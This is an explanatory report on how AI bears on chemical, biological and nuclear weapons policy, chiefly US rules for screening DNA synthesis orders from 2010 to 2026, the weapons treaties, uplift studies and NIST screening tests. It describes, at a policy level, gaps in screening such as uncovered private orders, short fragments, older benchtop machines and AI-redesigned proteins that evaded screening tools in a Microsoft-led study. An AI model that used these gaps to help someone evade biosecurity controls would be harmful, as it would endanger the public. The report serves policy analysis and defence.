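# AI policy norms and standards for biological, chemical and nuclear security: who sets them and how companies adopt them

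## What these rules cover and who can make them

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are difficult to make. For decades governments have tried to keep them rare by controlling materials and equipment and by holding one another to treaties. Anyone with an internet connection can now ask an AI system for expert help, which those controls never had to address. Since about 2023, governments, standards bodies, treaty organisations, scientists and AI companies have written new rules, and adapted some older ones, to keep AI systems from helping people build such weapons.

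Some of these rules apply to AI models and others to the DNA, chemicals or nuclear material that a weapon needs, and they do not form a single system. Breaking some of them is a crime, while others are published company policies that the company can change at short notice. Adopting a rule, by signing it or writing it into one's own procedures, is different from adhering to it, which means doing what it says.

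### What AI could contribute

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, works in ordinary language and could advise a would-be attacker by pulling together scattered literature, explaining a procedure or suggesting why an experiment failed. A biological design model learns from biological data and produces predictions or designs, such as a new protein or a stretch of DNA. Evo 2, built by the non-profit Arc Institute with Stanford University and the chip designer Nvidia, learned from about nine trillion DNA base pairs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers have used the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. Nobody has yet published a case of AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in the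 laboratory.

The distinction matters for rule-making because developers can train a language model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. A biological design model mostly takes in sequences and structures, not written requests it could refuse, so Chan and colleagues argue that safety depends more on controls outside the model, above all on who may use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools that found only 3% had any safeguards.

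In practice, language models and biological tools are becoming harder to separate. AI agents (language models that can run other software) now operate biological tools for users, so a person who could not run a design model may be able to get its output by asking in plain English. It is unclear how much this adds to the risk, and there is little research on it.

Most of the argument over how strict the rules should be is about uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with what they could do without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that researchers on human performance use the word more broadly, for any measurable gain from AI, while safety researchers chiefly mean gains that create or amplify risk. Uplift is relative in both senses, so a model that recites a textbook gives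 none to someone who already owns the textbook.

Researchers typically measure uplift by giving one group an AI model and another group the internet alone, then asking both to do the same task. Real weapons work could break national law or the weapons treaties, so the tasks are usually harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

The results so far differ between the screen and the laboratory bench. Chan and colleagues review the main ones:

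- OpenAI tested 100 participants with GPT-4 and found at most a mild gain in accuracy over internet access, which was not statistically significant.
- The research organisation RAND ran an exercise in planning attacks and found no significant difference in the viability of plans made with and without a language model.
- A randomised study put 153 participants to work on real laboratory tasks. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete them, though they made modest gains on intermediate steps.
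- A 2026 study used eight sets of tasks on a computer, and there novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

Another bench experiment, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to give a statistically significant answer either way.

People interpret this evidence differently. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Atlantic Council, 2026) holds that language models can already give meaningful technical guidance across the whole process of engineering a pathogen. Chan and colleagues think that tacit knowledge, the skill people gain only through practice, remains a substantial barrier, though they also report a critique that such trials overemphasize it. Both views rest on limited data. A null result from mid-2025 models is weak evidence about their stronger successors, and high scores on computer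 tasks are a poor guide to what people can do in a lab.

Uplift also depends on who is being helped. A lone novice gains information but still has to do the physical work. A state programme already has experts, so it gains less in relative terms, but a small improvement to its work could matter more.

### The two places where policy can act

A weapon design cannot cause harm until someone turns it into physical material. Policy can target the AI model before that step or target the step itself. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats safeguards on AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis as the two critical choke points for biological weapons.

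A developer can apply three kinds of safeguards to the model itself. It can test for dangerous abilities before release. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block harmful questions and answers. It can also restrict access, such as by offering a powerful biological tool only to researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked. All of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can run a copy on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor or withdraw it. Further training can also bring back abilities the developer tried to leave out. Most biological AI tools are open in this way.

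At the physical step, the controls depend on the weapon. For biological weapons, the main control is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each order and customer before making it. Benchtop synthesizers complicate this because they let buyers make DNA in their own laboratories without having to order it from an outside supplier. Chemical weapons controls cover toxic chemicals and their ingredients, and nuclear weapons controls cover enriched uranium and plutonium.

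These physical barriers are higher for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. According to CSIS, Saddam Hussein's Iraq spent around $10 billion on a nuclear weapons programme that failed. In 2017, two Canadian scientists doing vaccine research recreated the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, using DNA made by a commercial supplier. This difference largely explains why so much of the new rule-making is about biology.

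Progress in AI models can also weaken the physical check. Screening software has relied heavily on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI tools redesigned proteins of concern so that existing screening did not reliably recognise them. The researchers disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised screening methods performed substantially better. The experiment is a reason not to rely on controls at only one of the two points. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends measures at both, including filters on the inputs and outputs of biological design models, better enforcement of existing protections on materials and equipment, and checks before DNA synthesis.

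### Kinds of rule, from weakest to strongest

| Kind of rule | Who can write it | Whom it binds | What happens on breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | The company, until it changes the policy | Criticism, but no set penalty | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to capability thresholds |
| Voluntary commitment | A company or group, sometimes at a government's request | Those who make the promise | Damage to reputation, or exclusion from the group | The screening protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA makers |
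| Government guidance | A government agency | Nobody; it advises | Nothing directly | The US health department's 2010 guidance on screening DNA orders |
| Technical standard | A standards body or a government institute | Those who adopt it, or whom a contract or law obliges to | Loss of a certificate or a contract | The screening standards that the White House has told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop |
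| Funding condition | The government body that pays | Those who accept the money | Loss of the money | The US policy of November 2026 on buying synthetic DNA |
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone the law covers within its territory | Fines, court orders or prison | The law behind the US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls listed pathogens and toxins |
| Treaty | States, by negotiation | The states that join | Consultation, inspection or referral to the United Nations | The Biological Weapons Convention |

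The table's order is approximate. The rules near the top are the quickest to write, which helps when models change every few months, but they depend on goodwill. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes company safety frameworks as useful but unstandardised and exposed to competitive pressure, since a company that holds back a model is at a disadvantage if its rivals do not do the same. Breaking a public promise could have legal consequences in some cases, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose claims deceive consumers. But the law against deception does not oblige any company to make a safety promise.

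Guidance and technical standards are weak on their own but can gain force when another rule refers to them. This has happened with DNA screening in the United States. The gene synthesis consortium wrote a common protocol for its own members, and industry standards and requirements for federally funded research then extended the process. The November 2026 policy goes further and requires everyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers.

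A privately financed laboratory that takes no federal grants can ignore a condition attached to federal funding, and so can a supplier willing to do without federally funded customers. This gap is the Belfer Center's main complaint about American DNA screening, and the center wants a rule that covers private orders too.

### The three weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 and has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* from the UN disarmament office (UNODA). Members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, or to help anyone else obtain them. Article I, as reproduced by the National Academies Press, covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", where their type and quantity have no peaceful justification. The ban therefore applies to a pathogen that someone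 designs with an AI model for use as a weapon, just as it does to a natural one.

The Convention is hard to enforce because it has no inspection body. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V, or it can ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, an account of a 2025 workshop with about 25 experts, describes the Convention and norms like it as poorly suited to the challenges AI brings. The ban itself is wide, so the main problem seems to be checking compliance.

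The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar ban but much stronger provisions for verification and enforcement. Under Article I, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty*, members undertake never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty forbids. The ban on assistance covers helping individuals and groups as well as other states, according to *Information About the Convention* from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections, and a member can also demand a challenge inspection of another. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* says these can take place "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal. Members can suspend a violator's rights under the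 treaty and take grave cases to the United Nations.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 covers nuclear weapons and divides its members into two groups. The five states that tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a state without them to make one. All other members promise not to make or acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

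All three treaties bind states, and they apply to laboratories and AI companies only through national law. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention therefore requires each member to take whatever national measures are needed to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory. How well the treaties cover AI developers depends on the laws each country has enacted.

### The gap in United States federal law

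The United States is home to many of the leading AI companies but has little federal law on AI and biosecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (16 November 2026), there is no single, overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond those in the Federal Select Agent Program. That programme covers only certain agents and toxins; CSIS counted 63 on its list. Oversight of everything else is a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance that varies with the experiment and the organism. Congress has passed no statute that gives the government broad authority to regulate AI.

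The executive branch wrote two policies in 2026 that apply mainly to laboratories and DNA suppliers, so a company could comply with both and still release a biological design model without safeguards. The July policy on high-risk life sciences research applies when scientists plan to create or modify a dangerous agent based on computational work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including developing software that could design new agents, unless an entity of concern, such as a hostile country, is involved. The November policy on DNA orders places duties on suppliers and their customers but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, not necessarily on developers of AI models or design tools.

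The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would regulate AI developers directly, covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Evo 2 took far fewer, so the bill would not cover a developer that makes only biological models of Evo 2's size. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was reworking the text and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Meanwhile, states are writing their own AI laws, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). One of the main disputes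 over the federal bill is how much of that state legislation it should be allowed to override.

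## United States rules on screening DNA orders, 2010 to 2026

Most laboratories that need a particular gene order it by entering the sequence on a supplier's website, and the supplier makes and ships the DNA. Screening these orders began in the United States as an industry practice. The government later issued written advice on screening, then made it a condition of federal research funding. No federal law requires every supplier to screen, and much of the debate in 2026 was about whether there should be such a law.

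### From industry practice to government advice

In 2002 researchers made poliovirus from chemicals, and people began to treat DNA synthesis as a security problem. According to the genomics institute JCVI, they feared that a terrorist could build a virus from its genetic sequence without obtaining a sample. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe the response as a progression of reactive steps by the government and private groups. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government issue screening guidelines for suppliers.

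*Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that voluntary industry rules reinforced by government policy would work better than regulations, which take a long time to write and are hard to update as the technology changes. The United States roughly followed this approach for the next decade and a half.

In the mid-2000s, private groups wrote screening software that suppliers could choose to use. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium then agreed on a common protocol for screening orders and customers. Software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known DNA and lists the matches. Under the consortium's original method, which it called Top Homology, an employee then checked the full list for possible threats.

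The US health department (HHS) issued the government's first advice in 2010, the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, after a November 2009 draft drew 22 responses. It recommended a different method, Best Match, in which a supplier flags an order if the closest known relative of any part of it comes from a listed pathogen or toxin. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, Best Match examined sequences in finer detail than the other method and gave suppliers a clear criterion, but it relied on a single match. HHS acknowledged this criticism and replied that it would be difficult to write consistent criteria for when a human should review an order.

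The 2010 guidance covered only double-stranded DNA. Critics pointed out at the time that customers were more likely to order shorter pieces, which the guidance did not cover.

In 2023, HHS replaced its voluntary 2010 guidance with the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, which was also voluntary. The new guidance covered all synthetic DNA and RNA, because laboratories can now convert one into the other, and benchtop synthesizers, which were becoming common. It set baseline standards for suppliers and synthesizer makers, and best practices for customers. HHS also wanted suppliers to have ways of detecting sequences designed to get around the government's lists.

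### The 2024 framework

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI made it a condition of federal research funding that researchers buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. Earlier policy had only advised screening. No statute let the government require every supplier to screen, but it could decide how researchers spent federal grants. According to an official explanation of the order, quoted in Science Business' *US launches new controls*, the condition would create "powerful incentives" for screening.

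Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, had made the economic case for this approach years earlier. In WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper*, she said that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed. Software does most of the screening, but when an order comes close to a match, a highly paid employee must identify the sequence and decide whether the customer may have it. A supplier that skips this step can charge less. Gronvall argued that screening would become a commercial advantage if federally funded researchers could buy only from suppliers that screen.

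The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) set out the details in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, released on 29 April 2024. Researchers spending federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers and manufacturers that adhered to the framework. According to a forum post from the time, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, suppliers had to screen customers and sequences, report suspicious orders to the FBI, keep records and meet some basic information security requirements.

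To check a sequence, suppliers examined each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, using software of their choice. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), they could also exempt sequences that technically counted as sequences of concern but posed no known risk. Harmless genes can resemble dangerous ones, so a supplier that stopped every such order would frustrate many legitimate customers.

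The framework's weak point was that suppliers vouched for their own compliance. CDC, the federal public health agency, provided a form for this, though suppliers could make the statement in another way. Molecular Assemblies' three-sentence *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* states that the company complies and promises to update the statement if that changes. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* makes the same kind of declaration. These statements are good evidence that companies adopted the framework, but much weaker evidence that their screening caught what it was supposed to catch.

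### Eighteen months without a replacement

Parts of the framework came into effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

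The stated goal of screening hardly changed between the Biden and Trump administrations. EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, supported an update in its comment *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025) and asked for the standards to be revisited regularly. Its later response to the order quoted Trump's call for screening that is "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable", the same three adjectives the Biden White House had used to announce the 2024 framework.

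OSTP missed the early August 2025 deadline by 15 months. The framework's standing in the meantime was unclear. A notice on the health department's site, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that an update would follow. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the administration "nixed" the framework. In mid-2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) published a letter asking OSTP whether it was considering tighter rules and what further authority, if any, it needed from Congress.

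The delay was a particular problem because the 2024 framework had a second stage, due on 13 October 2026. The screening window was to shrink from 200 nucleotides to 50 so that suppliers would detect shorter dangerous stretches within an order. Suppliers would also have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they look nothing like an entry on a government list. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, described this change as a shift from resemblance to function.

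Function is the better test in principle, especially now that AI tools can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. But it is much harder to apply, because a supplier cannot simply look up what an unfamiliar sequence does. The government had promised guidance on this before the deadline, but on 2 October, with eleven days left, Ram reported that none had appeared.

The second stage's start date passed, and on 5 November the White House replaced the whole framework, as the administration had been promising to do for a year and a half. The second stage was therefore in force for at most 23 days, without instructions. The new policy kept the figure of 50 nucleotides, and NIST was given the harder task of defining a sequence of concern.

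### One order under the November 2026 policy

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, also known as NSTM-6. It takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027. The fullest account of the policy is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats.

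Suppose that a university laboratory with a federal life sciences grant wants a gene 1,500 nucleotides long in November 2027. The order would go like this:

1. The laboratory has to choose a certified company, which the policy calls an "Adherent Supplier". The same duty applies to subrecipients, such as a second university that gets part of the grant.
2. The supplier verifies the customer. It has to establish that the person and the institution are legitimate before it makes anything.
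3. The supplier runs the sequence through a screener that NIST has verified. This applies to every order of 50 nucleotides or more, so the gene is well over the minimum. NIST also maintains the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them.
4. If the screener raises no flag and the customer checks out, the supplier makes the gene and ships it.
5. If the screener does raise a flag, the screener's operator reports the order directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier must also report any concern that it cannot resolve.
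6. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

A legitimate laboratory ordering an ordinary gene should notice very little of this. The biggest differences from 2024 are in the third and fifth steps. Suppliers used to choose their own screening software and declare it good enough. Now NIST has to verify the software, and it will also red-team screeners and suppliers by sending them test orders to see what gets through. The direct report matters because the older framework relied on suppliers alone to report suspicious orders, and suppliers have some commercial reason to give paying customers the benefit of the doubt.

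The laboratory might instead make the gene on a benchtop synthesizer. The 2024 framework mostly controlled who had these machines. Manufacturers were to check buyers, track transfers of the machines and sell the special chemicals they use only to legitimate users, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A trusted buyer could still make almost anything. Under the new policy, the machine itself must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The policy allows some offline use, but only under conditions that NIST has verified.

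A laboratory that buys a gene from an uncertified supplier could immediately lose its funding and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise what their scientists buy. The White House also tied compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A false statement generally breaks that law only if it matters to the government's decision to pay, and the new terms make it much harder for a university to argue that its DNA purchases did not matter.

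### The same order from a private laboratory

A start-up with only private investors could order the same 1,500-nucleotide gene from any supplier, because the policy places no duty on it.

Whether the order is screened depends on the supplier. A company that also sells to universities may well screen it the same way it screens university orders, because keeping two procedures is inconvenient, but NTI points out that nothing requires it to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The criminal law on listed pathogens would still apply to the start-up, but that law does not require a supplier to check the order first.

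The White House was aware of this gap and called for agencies to carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". NTI found no detail on how agencies would do that and no means of enforcing it. It is also not yet clear what suppliers will do on their own. The Congressional Research Service noted in mid-November that the gene synthesis consortium had not yet worked out how to fit the policy into its protocol.

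### What biosecurity experts made of it

Biosecurity experts gave the new policy "tempered praise," according to the subheading that Homeland Security Newswire lists for Phie Jacobs's report on their reactions in *Science*. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of that report, describes their views in some detail.

Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy and expected it to make DNA harder to misuse, but noted that it covers only researchers with federal funding. He hoped it would push suppliers to screen every customer, which would make misuse harder for a skilled person working alone. Suppliers could do so if most of them want federally funded customers, but it depends on each supplier's commercial judgement.

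Esvelt also criticised the 50-nucleotide minimum, because the policy does not require suppliers to screen anything shorter. Some of the strongest supporters of screening share this concern. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), writing for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has made DNA screening one of its main causes, call the policy "a big step" but say that screening at the length of whole genes is no longer enough as a standalone safeguard. They are working on ways to screen shorter fragments, and on algorithms that hold up against attempts to evade screening with AI. They say they would give screening a lower priority if technical change made it much less reliable.

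Gronvall raised the issue of benchtop machines that laboratories already own. The rule on refusing jobs applies only to new machines, and many older ones are in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but does not require them to. This measure seems weak, because a working synthesizer is expensive and its owner does not have to give it up. Monrad and colleagues think these machines need to be secured and know of nobody who works on the problem full-time.

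Most of the policy depends on NIST, which has to write the standards, verify the screeners, maintain the list and test the suppliers. Endy warned that NIST has much to do in little time, without certain funding, and the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". NIST already runs a programme with outside partners to improve screening standards, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes its benchmarks as maturing. Still, if NIST falls behind, suppliers will have no verified screener to use, and the rest of the procedure depends on their having one. Esvelt also expected a heavy workload for the biosafety officers at each institution.

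Gronvall's broadest objection was that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without ordering new DNA, and that the policy applies only in the United States. She supports screening but sees it as one measure among many, and wants more spending on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate. Sentinel Bio is addressing part of her objection by starting a programme on other places where checks might work, including contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

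### Why suppliers and AI executives asked for a law

Many of the companies the policy affects had asked for something stronger before it appeared. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reported that on 3 June 2026 a group of scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter supporting compulsory screening and record-keeping. They called on legislators to make screening "mandatory" for orders and for the equipment that makes DNA.

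The letter's signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped to organise the letter. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, including some members of the gene synthesis consortium.

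Responsible suppliers already pay to screen DNA orders, and competitors that do not screen can undercut them. As Gronvall points out, the fixed cost of screening takes up more of the price as DNA gets cheaper. The preamble to the November policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete at this disadvantage. A funding condition helps only with customers who hold federal grants, so removing the advantage of not screening requires a rule for the whole market. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation of that kind.

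The AI executives had different reasons. Screening by suppliers helps protect against misuse when a model's own safeguards fail, and it works for openly published models too. The executives may also have favored it because, as ChinaTalk observes, the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers and very little on AI developers. They were asking Congress to regulate another industry. That does not make the proposal a bad one, and the suppliers were asking for the same thing, but the letter is poor evidence of how AI companies would respond to binding rules on their models.

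Another argument for a law is that it lasts longer. In July 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that Congress should write screening into law to prevent "policy whiplash between administrations" (ARI, 2025). Suppliers and customers are reluctant to invest in a system that the next president may withdraw, and the fate of the 2024 framework supports this. The November policy is also an executive document, so a future administration could revise or drop it, and it calls for a review at least every four years.

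ARI wanted the law to include a process for updating the technical rules, so that Congress would not have to legislate each time the science changed. This would partly address the earlier concern in *Double-Edged DNA* that regulation is too rigid for a fast-moving field. Hopkins also raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains enough influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. The risk is real here because the established suppliers want the law and have most of the expertise the government would need to write it.

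### The bills in Congress and California

Mandatory screening had supporters in both parties well before the letter. ARI (2026) traces the idea to an earlier bill, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, and describes a letter to the White House led by Representative Julia Brownley and signed by five Republicans and five Democrats. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also included gene synthesis screening.

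The main Senate bill is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced on 29 January 2026. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, is working on it with him. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. Providers would have to do this regardless of who pays for the research.

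S. 3741 also goes beyond DNA orders. It would set up a testing environment, or "sandbox", at NIST for biosecurity tools, which the government could use before writing rules around them. It would also require an assessment of all existing federal powers over biosecurity and a plan to close the gaps. The executive branch would then have to start carrying out that plan within current law.

The House bill is H.R. 10197. ChinaTalk attributes the House effort to August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, and calls it narrower than the Senate's. A narrower bill can be easier to pass, and Hopkins lists congressional gridlock among the main obstacles to any screening law. But a narrower bill would also postpone the wider review of federal biosecurity powers.

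NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. Its preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether or not the buyer receives federal money, and would apply to both foreign and American sales. The Department of Commerce would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test the screeners, including against AI-designed sequences. This would keep most of the November policy's mechanisms and extend them to buyers it leaves out.

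California legislators have also considered a bill, AB 1864. A state can regulate private orders without waiting for Congress, though suppliers that sell nationwide would prefer one national rule to several state ones.

Neither federal bill had become law when NTI published its proposal on 12 November 2026. Both lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. NTI hopes the next Congress will pass a single merged law early in its term.

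## Technical standards for testing DNA screening, and rules outside the United States

Two DNA suppliers can both screen orders and still treat the same order differently. One might flag any gene from a listed virus, while the other flags only genes that help the virus cause disease. A rule that requires screening therefore needs a technical standard, and the November 2026 policy left most of the work of developing one to NIST. The European Union and New Zealand have proposed screening laws that would need the same kind of detail.

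### What a screening standard has to settle

A standard has to define which sequences count as dangerous, and that definition has widened over time. According to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, the earliest American guidance covered only sequences unique to regulated pathogens and toxins. Suppliers now commonly look for genes that come from those agents and contribute to disease or toxicity. The most advanced screening is also meant to catch sequences that have the same effects but come from an unregulated organism or an AI design tool.

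Suppliers have often drawn up their screening lists separately. Wheeler, Carter and colleagues (2024) warned in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that a customer could therefore send an order to several companies, hoping that one would not flag it.

The standard also has to specify how closely an order must match a known pathogen or toxin before the software flags it. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software can compare either the DNA or the protein it encodes. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so comparing proteins finds some matches that comparing DNA would miss. A lower threshold catches more of a dangerous gene's distant relatives but also flags more harmless sequences, so the standard needs limits on both missed threats and false alarms.

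Under the 2024 framework, suppliers vouched for their own screening, which "permitted dangerous gaps" according to ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). ARI wanted independent assessors to test how suppliers handle suspicious customers as well as suspicious sequences, since good software is little use if staff ship orders without checking who placed them.

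### Missed orders and false alarms

NIST has run a monthly test for DNA suppliers since August 2025. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a set of 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are dangerous, 200 are harmless and 600 are ungraded. The supplier marks each one "flag" or "no flag". To pass, it must flag more than 95% of the dangerous sequences (sensitivity) and label more than 75% of all graded sequences correctly (accuracy). By July 2026 the median scores were 96.75% for sensitivity and 97.88% for accuracy.

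Those scores work out as follows over the 400 graded sequences:

| Supplier | Dangerous sequences missed, out of 200 | Harmless sequences flagged, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| One with both median scores | 6 or 7 | About 2 |
| One that only just passes | 9 | 90 |

Suppose each supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of which contain a sequence of concern. (These numbers are invented to show the scale.) Each supplier would miss fewer than one of the ten on average, but the first would raise about 1,000 false alarms and the second about 45,000. An employee has to look into every false alarm, so the second supplier would probably go out of business or change its software.

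The pass mark may be so much looser for false alarms because suppliers already have a commercial reason to avoid them, whereas missing a dangerous order has no consequences for a supplier unless someone finds out.

The harmless sequences in this example's test are not a random sample of ordinary orders, so the real false-alarm rate could be higher or lower. Someone trying to evade screening would also not order at random. Such people seem to be very rare, though. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, quoted in Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Almost every alarm will therefore lead to a legitimate customer, even when it correctly flags a harmful sequence.

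### Screening by resemblance and by function

AI tools can redesign a protein until it no longer resembles anything in a database. In *Beyond sequence similarity*, Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) therefore argue for screening by function instead of by resemblance. The software would predict what a protein does and flag it if the predicted function is hazardous.

Abel and colleagues argue that software could judge proteins despite the huge number of possible ones, because working proteins have to meet strict physical and chemical requirements, which a model can learn. They would start with toxins, the easiest case, then move on to the more complex functions that let a pathogen cause disease.

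*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports that no tool of this kind is ready for everyday use, and that it is unclear whether software could ever predict a hazardous function from a very short piece of a heavily redesigned sequence. A supplier would probably need to consider the customer's identity and other orders too.

### The Microsoft-led study

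For now, suppliers screen orders by their resemblance to known dangerous sequences. A team led by Microsoft researchers tested whether openly available AI software could redesign dangerous proteins so that this screening would miss them (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, 2 October 2025). They worked entirely on computers, generating about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins and running them through four screening tools.

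The tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed thousands of the redesigned versions. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in the preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that only some of the tools had trouble detecting the redesigned sequences reliably. After developers deployed software updates, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer measures rated as more likely to work like the original protein. It makes sense to concentrate on these variants, because a toxin that no longer works is not much of a threat.

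But computer measures only imperfectly predict which variants would work, and the researchers did not make any of the proteins. NIST, Microsoft and Twist Bioscience ran a separate laboratory experiment with safe proteins as stand-ins. The AI tools produced variants whose predicted structure was close to the original's but which did not necessarily keep its function. The number of designs that got past screening is therefore probably higher than the number of real threats that would get past it.

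The follow-up study in July 2026 tested whether the updated tools could recognise shorter pieces of the redesigned sequences. This mattered because the United States planned to move to a 50-nucleotide minimum. Two of the four tools still worked well at about 50 nucleotides without further changes. Of the remaining two, one missed too much and the other raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better.

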